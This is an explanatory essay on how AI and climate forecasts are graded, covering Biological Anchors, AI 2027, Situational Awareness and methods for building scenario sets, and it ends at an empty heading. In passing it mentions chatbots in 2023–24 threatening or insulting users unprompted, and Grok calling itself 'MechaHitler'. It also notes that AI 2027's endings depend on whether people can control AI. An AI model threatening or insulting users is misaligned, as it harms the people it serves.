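James Hansen's 1988 climate projection is the best-known case. Its middle scenario overestimated later warming by about 54%, partly because it assumed that climate forcing would grow 27% faster than it did. Correcting for this leaves an error of roughly 20% in the model's temperature response to forcing, which is within the uncertainty. The correction also raises the projection's skill score, measured against a "no change" baseline, from 0.48 to 0.79.

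J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection, the one that went from passing to failing, scored 0.91 on warming but only 0.41 on the response. Like several early models, it left out the time oceans take to absorb heat, which made it too sensitive. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing too low. Because these errors cancelled, anyone grading by temperature alone would have preferred Mitchell's model to Hansen's, despite having no reason to expect the errors to keep cancelling.

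Correcting the inputs made some projections score worse and others better, and the average skill was 0.69 on both tests, which suggests that the correction was not just a way of excusing bad forecasts. The correction also used forcing figures that the modellers had published beforehand. A more serious worry is that wide uncertainty makes the second test easy to pass. McKitrick (2020), a critic of the study, argues that the records are too short to estimate the response reliably, though his alternative method discards much of the information in them.

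### How Biological Anchors works

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy applied a similar structure to AI in 2020, in a report usually called Biological Anchors. It forecasts when someone will be able to afford the computation needed to train transformative AI. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, summarizes the method, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. The main estimates assume an AI model ten times the size of a human brain and differ in how long each practice attempt at a task lasts. Another estimate, the "evolution anchor", uses all the computation done by all animals in history.
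2. Weight the estimates. According to Epoch AI, Cotra kept back 10% for the chance that all of them were far too low.
3. Lower the requirement each year as algorithms improve.
4. Forecast how much computation a dollar will buy and how much developers will spend on one training run.
5. Work out the probability, for each year, that the affordable amount exceeds the requirement.

Cotra's median was about 2050. Karnofsky summarizes the results as a probability of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040.

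If growth is steady, the core of the calculation is simple:

$$\text{years to wait} = \frac{\log(\text{computation required} / \text{computation available})}{\log(\text{yearly growth factor})}$$

The growth factor applies to effective computation, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. If developers have three times the computation and use it twice as efficiently, effective computation grows sixfold.

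### Comparing the inputs with what happened

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares these growth rates with later figures from Epoch AI, using John Crox's review of a newer version of the model.

| Yearly growth | Assumed | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in a leading training run | about 2.8 times (implied by the other two rows) | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
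| Effective computation | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra was close on spending and on the price of computation, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Her forecast left out the possibility that developers would train each model for longer. Her large error was in algorithms, which improved by 200% a year rather than the 30% she had assumed.

Small yearly differences compound, so over five years the error in algorithms alone reaches (3.0/1.3)⁵, or about 65-fold. The error in physical computation adds a factor of less than four.

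Alexander estimates the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Growth of 3.6 times a year would close it in 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in 12. Cotra's actual median was later than this calculation suggests, partly because she expected spending growth to slow.

Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added AI's help with AI research, had a median date of 2043. When Crox put in Epoch AI's figures, the date moved to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the model was sound apart from one or two inputs, since 2030 is close to what many forecasters now expect.

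This is weaker support than the climate models received. Hausfather and colleagues put corrected inputs into the comparison and checked the result against measured temperatures. Crox's corrected date matches other people's forecasts, but many of those forecasters look at the same trends in computation. So far, evaluators have graded the inputs to Biological Anchors but not its central assumption, that transformative AI arrives at about the time developers can afford that much computation.

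### How fast do algorithms improve?

Cotra's main source on algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), which measured how much computation it took to train an image classifier to the level AlexNet had reached in 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so efficiency had doubled every 16 months, or grown by about 68% a year.

Cotra then slowed this down to about 30%. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow test with a clear score, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure improvements on it. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

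That adjustment explains only part of the error. If she had used 68% unchanged, she would still have been about 18-fold too low after five years. The larger problem was treating one image-recognition task, matching AlexNet, as representative. That task was easy by 2019, and Alexander explains that the measured pace varies by an order of magnitude between tasks and is slower on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the efficiency gains.

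The later estimate of 200% isn't settled either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, put efficiency gains at about sixfold a year. At that rate, Cotra's error over five years would be about 2,000-fold rather than 65-fold.

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, and to infer it they have to know how much computation older and newer models used. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude models had typically been too high. If the estimate for a new model is twice the true figure, the actual efficiency gain is twice the estimated gain.

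Errors of this kind would make Cotra's forecast of physical computation look better and her forecast of algorithms look even worse. The size of these changes is unclear because Kaplan was describing one company's models. Effective computation, the product of the two, would change less because overstating one factor understates the other.

### Is the brain a useful guide to dates?

In 2021, Yudkowsky objected to the mechanism behind Moravec's forecast. He argued that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph only the first, and Yudkowsky thought that not knowing either of the others was enough to ruin the forecast. He thought Cotra's more elaborate forecast had the same flaw.

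Yudkowsky compared forecasting AGI from the brain's computation to forecasting it from the brain's energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy so differently. He expected them to use computation just as differently, so the amount the brain uses wouldn't help predict when AGI will arrive.

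This criticism seems right about how little the brain tells us, but it doesn't refute the whole model. Effective computation has been a good measure of progress since 2020, whereas watts would not have been. That supports using computation to measure how fast AI is advancing, but it doesn't show that the brain comparison is even roughly right about how much computation transformative AI will need.

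Yudkowsky also backtested the algorithm input. If algorithmic efficiency had grown at Cotra's rate since 2006, it would have risen about 50-fold by 2021. Researchers using 2006 techniques should then have been able to match any 2021 AI with 50 times as much computation as it used, which he found absurd. This was a thought experiment, but the input he tested turned out to be the furthest off.

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that developers almost certainly wouldn't build transformative AI by the brute-force training in the model, and that computation probably wasn't the only obstacle. He wrote that the model, unlike climate models, doesn't try to include every major factor. He still thought the model could show which dates would be surprising. By 2060, for example, developers would be able to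 afford almost any training run anyone could imagine needing, so he would be mildly surprised if transformative AI hadn't arrived. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he added that Yudkowsky had wrongly given the impression that the model assumes AI will come from present methods.

Yudkowsky answered that even a loose upper bound assumes the imagined method would work at all. No amount of computation helps if the training process can't produce the ability.

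Bounds are also hard to test. The late bound can't be proven wrong for decades, and the early one is already being challenged. Karnofsky wrote that he would have little sympathy for anyone who gave transformative AI more than a 50% chance by 2036. The AI Futures Project now gives a 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028. That forecast may be wrong, but views like it are no longer unusual.

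### Who was vindicated?

Alexander restarted the argument with a review in 2026. He credited Cotra with foreseeing that progress would come from more computation and would be smooth enough to measure. Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to invalidate her calculation, and Alexander thought none had. But he also credited Yudkowsky with a different argument, that AI would come before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better.

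Yudkowsky's defenders replied that a forecast should be judged by its date, and that reasoning models, which spend extra computation working through a problem before answering, were the kind of change he meant. Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when these models appeared. Alexander thinks the change is real but too small to count as a new paradigm.

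Neither side had said beforehand how large a change would count, so we can't settle the point from the evidence. Another of Yudkowsky's guesses is just as hard to grade. He suspected that the exact GPT design, trained by the methods of 2021, would stop improving at about the level he expected GPT-4 to reach, but developers have since changed the methods.

Yudkowsky looks closer to the truth on dates, though he made no forecast precise enough to score. Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the current median, a bad miss if that median is right. Her report's advantage was that other people could find the faulty number and replace it. The blogger Nostalgebraist had already pointed to the thin evidence on algorithms, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had correctly guessed that they would improve faster than she assumed.

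### Finding the input that matters

Sensitivity analysis changes a model's inputs to see how much the answer moves. Using the simple formula above, with twelve orders of magnitude to cover, the results are:

| Change | Years to wait |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Algorithms improve 3.0 times a year, not 1.3 | 13 |
| Physical computation grows 3.6 times a year, not 2.8 | 18 |
| Requirement is ten times lower | 20 |
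| Requirement is a million times lower | 11 |

How far you vary an input matters as much as which input you vary. A tenfold error in the requirement makes little difference, but the brain comparison can still matter, because changing the assumed length of a practice attempt can change the requirement by a factor of millions. A year, for example, is about 30 million times as long as a second. Alexander reports that dropping all the anchors except the most plausible one barely changes the result, because the highest and lowest cancel out, but this doesn't help someone who thinks the most plausible anchor is wrong.

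Cotra let readers adjust the inputs. Hobbhahn objected that she had given important ones, including algorithmic efficiency, a single value instead of a range, and that this made the forecast overconfident. In a fuller analysis, the evaluator draws every input at random from its range, runs the model thousands of times, and checks which inputs account for the spread in the answers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, did this for a model of whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no extra chips or researchers. In the model, AI has to take over more research tasks, and also get more done per unit of computation on the tasks it has taken over. Each has a rate of return, and progress keeps accelerating only if

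$$\min(r_E, r_C) > 1$$

The efficiency parameter, $r_E$, is the number of times output per unit of computation doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The capability parameter, $r_C$, is the number of times the ceiling that the remaining human-only tasks place on research doubles for the same increase in effort. Even very efficient AI doesn't help much if people still have to do the slowest tasks, nor does AI that can do every task if there is only enough computation to run a few copies.

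Tadepalli estimated $r_C$ at 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22, and $r_E$ at 1.07, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. The explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. It never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, and learning all the other inputs would remove 24%.

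Existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. Six years after Biological Anchors, the input Cotra had researched least is still the one forecasters most need to estimate more precisely. Readers shouldn't treat the 49% as anything like a measured probability.

Varying a model's inputs can't reveal what the model leaves out. Tadepalli's model includes only the computation that runs automated researchers, not the computation they need for experiments or for training new models. If the omitted computation were the bottleneck, varying the existing inputs would not show it.

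### When an input hardly matters

Sensitivity analysis can also expose a bad formula, as it did in the timelines model that the AI Futures Project published alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025. One version extended the trend in AI time horizons but made each doubling take 10% less time than the one before. That June, an outside review, *A Deep Critique of AI 2027's Bad Timeline Models*, argued that this curve produced early dates almost regardless of where it started.

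The arithmetic is easy to check. If the first doubling takes six months, then $n$ doublings take

$$60 \times (1 - 0.9^n) \text{ months}$$

On this curve, ten doublings take 39 months and twenty take 53. If today's AI could handle only tasks a thousand times shorter than it can now, about ten more doublings would be needed, but the forecast date would be just 14 months later. With a constant doubling time of six months, it would be five years later. The curve completes any number of doublings within 60 months.

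The forecasters corrected some errors but defended the idea of acceleration. They argued that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a reason to expect the curve to bend at some point, but it doesn't justify the figure of 10% per doubling or the assumption that the bend starts now.

In December 2025 the forecasters released a rebuilt model, whose forecast for the full automation of coding was several years later than the old model's. Most of the delay came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point, so the critique was not the only reason for the change. But the critique exposed a real weakness within months, without needing any outcome to check against, because the forecasters had published their method in enough detail for a stranger to rerun it.

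Sarma and colleagues want this sort of review to be routine. They recommend that several institutions, independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, challenge the core assumptions of influential AI forecasting models, publish sensitivity analyses and compare predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in.

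## How can a detailed scenario be graded as events unfold?

A scenario has no formula that outsiders can rerun, but its claims can be checked at different times, so people can start grading it long before the period it covers ends. The most closely graded example is *AI 2027*, which follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tried to make it as concrete and quantitative as possible.

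### Why a false story can still be informative

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of happening. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten happen is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%.

The steps in most scenarios aren't independent, because the same technology drives several of them. Suppose progress is equally likely to be fast, giving each of ten steps a 95% chance, or slow, giving each a 65% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is 31%, compared with 11% if they were independent. The whole scenario is still probably false, and real scenarios have far more than ten details.

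In both cases, though, eight of the ten steps come true on average, so a grader can learn something by counting how many did. If the steps are independent and each really has an 80% chance, at least seven will come true 88% of the time, compared with 17% if each has a 50% chance.

A scenario's ending can be likely even if its joint probability is low, because other paths may lead to the same ending. AI could automate AI research even if nothing in the *AI 2027* story about China comes true. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, considers the scenario unlikely but finds its basic elements individually plausible, and these two judgments are compatible.

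A scenario's dates can be too early even if the writer gives every step its most likely length. Suppose each of ten steps will most likely take one month but takes two on average, because some steps drag on. The scenario will cover the steps in ten months, while the real sequence will take twenty on average. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario one period at a time, so it may have this bias. They have also said that 2027 was their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later, so it would not be very surprising if events ran slower than the scenario.

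### From predictions to a pace

One way to grade a scenario is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly following it and how fast, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. The AI Futures Project used this method in February 2026 to grade its predictions for 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). For each quantity, it estimated a pace of progress, where 100% means that reality is moving as fast as the scenario and 50% means half as fast.

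For a quantity that grows exponentially, one way to calculate the pace is

$$\text{pace} = \frac{\log(\text{actual}/\text{start})}{\log(\text{predicted}/\text{start})}$$

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and a scenario predicts it will double four times in a year, to 16. Instead it doubles 2.6 times, to about 6. The pace is 65% of the prediction (2.6/4), but the level is only 38%. If both trends continue for another year, the pace will still be 65% of the prediction, but the level will be only 14%. The pace is more useful for adjusting dates, because at that pace the quantity would reach 16 after about eighteen months instead of twelve.

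The results varied a lot between metrics:

| Metric | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | Best score of 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Value of the leading company | $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached it in October 2025 |
| Coding time horizon at 80% success | A curve from the group's April 2025 model | 104% of the predicted pace, or 66% by another version of the curve |
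| Computing power | Continued rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest single training run |
| How much AI speeds up the software side of AI research | A growing speedup | Well behind |

Fifteen quantitative predictions had come due. The simple average of their paces was 75%, and the median was 84%. But seven of the fifteen were about computing power, and the group thought most of its uncertainty was about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power. It therefore sorted the predictions into categories and combined those instead, which gave 58–66%, depending on the method. Its headline figure was about 65%.

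The scenario's takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, occupies 2027, which starts 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027. At the same pace, it would end in mid-2029. The group expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, so it moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

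### From 65% to 75%

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) repeated the exercise in August and estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo used 75% as a summary. The AI Futures Project calculated that the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. An automated coder is an AI so useful for coding that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it.

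Some of the rise was probably real. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters had already moved their dates earlier, and Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, Lifland said that company valuations were moving at 44% of the predicted pace in the February grading but were about on trend a few months later, near the $1 trillion predicted for April 2026.

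But the two figures cover different predictions. For the August grading, the group dropped old predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, which had been badly off. Dropping predictions that newer ones have replaced makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it can also remove a miss from the record. Without an August figure for the predictions on the February list, we can't tell how much of the ten-point rise came from faster progress.

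The August grading also included two clear misses. The worse one was the forecast of how many Americans would name AI as an important problem, where a survey showed no progress towards the predicted level. The group wondered whether it should have chosen a better measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year before. That may be right, but forecasters are more likely to question a measure after they score badly on it. The scenario also had China's government consolidating the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which the group conceded apparently hadn't happened. However, its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind was close to the measured gap of seven months.

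### How much depends on the grader's choices

Small changes in dates can greatly change a pace figure for a short period. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario came out in early April 2025. If the predicted date is the beginning of June and the actual date is the beginning of October, two months of predicted progress took six months, a pace of 33%. Using the end of each month instead gives three months of predicted progress in seven, or 43%.

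The grade also depends on the starting point. Second Thoughts argued that the 65% figure mainly reflected measures like test scores and data centres, whereas the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up AI research, which was moving at only 17% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo replied that the group had been harsh on itself. He said it had lowered its estimate of the early 2025 speedup after publication, which shifted the whole trend line down, but the slope was about what the scenario had predicted.

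As a hypothetical example, suppose the forecasters thought AI was speeding up research by 20% at the start and predicted 50% a year later. They now think the real figures were 5% at the start and 25% a year later. From the old starting point, the speedup has risen by 5 of the predicted 30 percentage points, which is 17% of the predicted pace. From the corrected one, it has risen by 20 points, which is 67% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo's reply defends the predicted rate of change well, but the error in the starting point still matters because it means AI has further to go before it can automate research.

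For coding tasks, the same data give a pace of 104% when compared with a central run of the group's April 2025 model, and 66% when compared with the curve the group published, which contained an error. The 104% figure should be used to judge the model, and the 66% figure to judge whether readers got an accurate forecast, because they saw the published curve.

By November, the speedup of AI research, which had been the measure furthest behind the scenario, was ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates for Anthropic that AI's contribution was five months ahead. Nineteen months after publication, it had therefore reached the level the scenario predicted for 24 months, which is about 126% of the scenario's pace.

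That figure is very uncertain. METR's researchers wouldn't have been surprised if overall progress at Anthropic was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its old pace. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much.

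Other data from the same autumn point the opposite way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at the length of real research tasks inside OpenAI that AI could complete 80% of the time. That length grew far more slowly from June to October than it does in *AI 2027*. METR's estimate relies on well-specified tests and Naam's on messy daily work at a different company, so they could both be accurate. An evaluator who had only one of the estimates would judge the scenario very differently depending on which one it was.

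### Vague statements

The AI Futures Project judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, but that judgment is harder to check. One prediction was that companies would update their models "frequently" instead of finishing them. The group marked it correct because releases had become more frequent, but a reader who had taken it to mean retraining every day or week gave it a B or B-minus.

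Another prediction was that 2025 would have no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots had threatened or insulted users unprompted. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", but the group couldn't decide whether this counted, because users had prompted some of the behaviour and some of it was spontaneous.

Claims about whether an AI has the right goals may be impossible to grade in time. A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can mark "the model was aligned" as true or false until something goes badly wrong. These claims are central to AI 2027, whose two endings depend on whether people can control the AI they build.

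### What outside graders found

Forecasters who grade themselves have an interest in the result, so it helps to compare their grades with other people's. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found in September 2025 that events were about one month behind the scenario after six months, which is a pace of about 83%. The group later gave itself a lower figure, and its choice to combine categories also lowered its score. Self-grading doesn't seem to have produced an especially generous figure in this case.

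*AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* (2026) covers 53 predictions and comes from someone with no connection to the group. By April 2026 its counts were:

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The tracker lists 27 of the 53 predictions (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the 22 that are emerging or not yet testable would raise the share to 27 of 31 (87%). Neither percentage is an accuracy rate, because a prediction that is "on track" can still fail.

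The tracker isn't completely independent, since it uses the AI Futures Project's own grading as one of its reference points. AI agents collect evidence each week, and a person approves status changes.

Its most interesting claim is that risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example is that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before an AI does so in the scenario. But finding flaws is itself a capability, so the example could equally show that AI's abilities are uneven and that hacking developed earlier than in the scenario.

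### Situational Awareness after two years

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of its predictions:

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| On track | AI outperforming college graduates at knowledge work by 2025–26; growth in effective computation; a huge rise in investment |
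| Wrong | Open-source AI fading away |
| Open | AGI by 2027; a formal US government AGI project by 2027–28 |
| Too early to grade | An intelligence explosion in 2027–29; superintelligence in the 2030s |

This tally omits an important miss, which the scorecard mentions but gives no verdict. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach a yearly rate of about $100 billion by mid-2026. *How did Leopold do?* (Harris, 2026) called this Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, because even the most generous estimate in March was $60 billion. A commenter thought that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, particularly with three months to go, and Harris softened the wording. They disagreed about how large an error should count as a miss, which neither Aschenbrenner nor the grader had set beforehand.

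Whether Aschenbrenner was right about open-source AI depends on how his prediction is read. The best open models were three to six months behind the best closed ones, so he was right if he meant only that the very best models would stay private. The scorecard instead uses the meaning a careful reader in 2024 would have taken from the essay, partly because the essay's policy advice depends on secrecy giving the United States a lasting lead. A commenter replied that open models were still far enough behind for closed ones to have a real advantage.

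The scorecard handles this dispute well by including a specific condition for changing the grade, which gives anyone who disagrees a number to argue about. The verdict would return to "open" if the gap widened to more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

### The record of an earlier story

Kokotajlo had written an earlier scenario, a 2021 blog post called *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described AI year by year up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't notice the post's publication date might take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after the post.

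This counts in his favour, since he wrote the post before ChatGPT existed. But the judgement is Scott Alexander's overall impression, not a count of hits and misses, and Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo has acknowledged at least one miss: AI propaganda had been less effective than he feared. People also remember the post because it held up. To know how unusual that was, someone would have to find other AI scenarios from about 2021 and grade them the same way.

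The post also stops before the hardest part, which is AGI and what follows. Kokotajlo had meant to cover it but "chickened out", as he puts it in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 what superintelligence looks like*. The post's success is therefore evidence that he can foresee several years of fairly continuous progress, but it gives little evidence about whether he can foresee what happens when AI takes over AI research.

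### The steps that matter most come last

*AI 2027* has the same problem within a single scenario. A reader of Second Thoughts called it "two stories", one in which AI keeps improving much as before until early 2027, and another in which it suddenly takes over most office work. Correct predictions about the first don't show that the second will happen.

Suppose an evaluator gives the takeoff a 20% chance. People who expect it would have given the events of 2025 and 2026 a 70% chance, and people who don't would have given them 60%. If those events happen, the evaluator should raise the chance of a takeoff only to about 23%. The early chapters could be almost entirely right and still be weak evidence for the takeoff, because both sides expected similar things.

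Lifland disagrees that the evidence has to be this weak. He expects plenty of signs before strong AGI that favour one view or the other, but thinks people will have to look for them carefully and run informative experiments. The speedup of AI research is the obvious sign to look for, so the secrecy around METR's evidence matters a lot.

Projecting from a pace figure also assumes that the later steps will happen and only their dates are uncertain. Even if the returns to AI research were too low for progress to accelerate, a pace of 75% would still give a date for the takeoff. There is also little reason to think that the pace before the takeoff determines the takeoff's speed. Stretching the scenario's takeoff by the 65% figure made it last about a year and a half, or two years after adjusting for slower growth, while Kokotajlo's median was about one year.

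The forecasters give the grading limited weight. The 75% figure led Kokotajlo to move his forecast earlier by only one month. He, Halstead and Lifland all worked on the same August grading, yet their medians for the automated coder were November 2027, January 2029 and January 2030. Kokotajlo was encouraged that three other methods, based on time horizons, coding speedups and revenue, gave similar dates for the automated coder. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

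Forecasters still disagreed after the November evidence. Lifland and colleagues all concluded that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepted that the evidence pointed towards earlier dates but still put the chance of that below 50%.

### Writing a scenario that others can grade

Many of these disputes were avoidable. Besides wording claims precisely, as any forecaster should, someone writing a scenario today can make it much easier to grade by following a few rules:

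1. Publish a list of the claims that matter, separately from the story. For each one, give the date, the starting value, the predicted value and the source that will settle it. If a starting value later turns out to be wrong, report the pace from both the old value and the new one.

2. Give each step a probability, assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Readers can then multiply the probabilities to see how likely the whole path is, and score each step when it comes due.

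3. Say whether the dates are medians or most likely dates. Lifland's own median for an AI similar to the automated coder was 2030 when *AI 2027* came out, which implies a pace of under 40%. The 65% result was slow for the scenario but fast for him.

4. Say how close a near miss has to be. A revenue forecast could count as correct within 25%, for example.

5. Choose the categories and weights before any results come in. If seven of fifteen predictions are about computing power, decide in advance whether they should count for nearly half the grade.

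6. Keep every prediction in the record. When the method changes, publish the result under both the old and new methods.

7. Ask people who don't share the forecast to grade it, and have them grade a rival scenario on the same list. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to offer prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A rival that assumed steady progress would provide a baseline, and the claims on which the two differed would be the ones worth watching.

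8. Name an early result that would count against the ending. For a story like *AI 2027*, this could be research at a leading company failing to speed up after AI had done most of the coding there for two years.

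## What are sets of scenarios good for, and how can they be judged?

*AI 2027* follows one main story, but governments and companies more often write several contrasting scenarios for the same years to see how a plan would fare in each. At most one of these scenarios can come close to what happens, so most will be wrong even in a well-made set, and counting the accurate ones is a poor way to judge the set as a whole.

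### Crossing two uncertainties

The simplest way to build a set uses two axes:

1. Choose the decision that the scenarios should inform, and how far ahead to look.
2. List the things outside the planner's control that could affect it.
3. Separate the fairly predictable ones from the uncertain ones. The number of 40-year-olds in twenty years' time is fairly predictable, for example, and goes into every scenario.
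4. Pick the two uncertainties that matter most, and give each two contrasting outcomes.
5. Combine the outcomes into four futures, and write an account of how the world reaches each one.
6. Try the plan in all four, and list early signs that would point to one future over the others.

Convergence Analysis, a group that researches AI scenarios, uses a larger grid. It combines three dates for AGI with three levels of difficulty in making AI safe, which gives nine scenarios. Considering timing and difficulty together can change which date someone prefers. A person might prefer AGI in twenty years to AGI in five, but might want it sooner if safety turned out to be easy.

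Two axes leave out a lot, because every other factor has to stay fixed or move with one of them. The corners may also differ greatly in plausibility. For example, a future with very capable AI and little adoption is nearly impossible if very capable AI always spreads quickly through the economy, but an economic skeptic would expect something close to it.

### Listing every combination

Morphological analysis can handle more factors. The analyst lists the factors and the possible states of each, then removes the combinations that contradict themselves. Five factors with three states each give $3^5 = 243$ combinations, but only 90 pairs of states from different factors. Checking the pairs is less work, and each pair that can't occur together rules out 27 combinations.

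The number of possible scenarios grows quickly as factors are added. In a study described by Convergence Analysis, Kyle Kilian and colleagues used 14 factors with 47 possible states in total, which make 15,116,544 combinations. They surveyed experts and used a computer to find four scenarios that represented clusters in the answers, so the scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the experts' forecasts.

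The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, described its method in more detail. Its team started with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent. For example, it dropped job losses because they would largely follow from what AI could do. Each remaining factor was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI could make AI research at least three times as fast. Nine questions give $2^9 = 512$ combinations of answers.

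The team then removed combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It describes four rules:

| What the team removed | Why |
|---|---|
| An escalating race between the US and China without automated AI research | Governments would be unlikely to race without the prospect of very rapid gains |
| No reliable way to give AI its developers' goals, and no automated AI research | The problem matters less if AI stays weaker |
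| A clear front-runner, a narrow American lead over China, and no international agreement | The team thought these couldn't all be true |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Possible, but less useful to policymakers |

Together these four rules leave 210 of the 512 combinations. The team reduced these to about ten by grouping similar futures and choosing the ones it thought policymakers most needed to see. Most of the narrowing therefore depended on judgment, even though the method looks mechanical. Two of the rules remove futures for being less relevant, so a future's absence from the set is not evidence that it's unlikely.

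Another problem with the third rule is that the Centre defines a narrow lead as less than a year in its list of factors, but as at least a year in its explanation of the rule. There is no contradiction to remove under the second definition, and under the first there is one only if the front-runner is American. A Chinese developer that was a year ahead would also satisfy all three conditions, and the rule excludes that future without discussing it.

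Twenty outside experts then commented on drafts. The team had assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict, but some of the experts suggested a long standoff, so the team wrote both endings. The published set, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, has five scenarios with two endings each.

The UK Government Office for Science chose its first set of AI scenarios, made in 2023, partly by vote. According to its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), five axes with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. Removing the incoherent ones left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

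### What kind of scenario is it?

Classifications of scenario work group projects by purpose and method, rather than grouping people by what they expect, as typologies of AI forecasts do. Knowing a project's purpose and method helps an evaluator choose a fair test for it.

A 2006 classification by Lena Börjeson and colleagues sorts scenarios by the question the user wants answered. Predictive scenarios answer "What will happen?", explorative ones "What can happen?", and normative ones "How can we reach a particular target?" An evaluator can compare a predictive scenario with the outcome. An explorative set should cover the important possibilities, and a normative scenario should describe a route that people could take.

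Van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues (2003) give a more detailed classification in *An updated scenario typology*. They examined about 70 scenario studies and grouped 14 characteristics under three themes: why people made the scenarios, how they made them, and what the scenarios contain. Each characteristic is a scale between two extremes, so a project that mixes intuitive stories with formal models can be placed between them. This makes the scheme better for describing projects than for sorting them into categories.

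Van Notten and colleagues warned that typologies go out of date as a field changes, and their own is now dated when applied to AI. They call a scenario long-term if it looks at least 25 years ahead and short-term if it looks 3 to 10 years ahead. By that rule, AI scenarios for 2030 are short-term, yet some sets range from a plateau in AI progress to superintelligence. The categories within a set of scenarios also go out of date. In 2026 the Government Office for Science separated job losses from adoption, because its 2023 version had mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to their work.

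### Should scenarios have probabilities?

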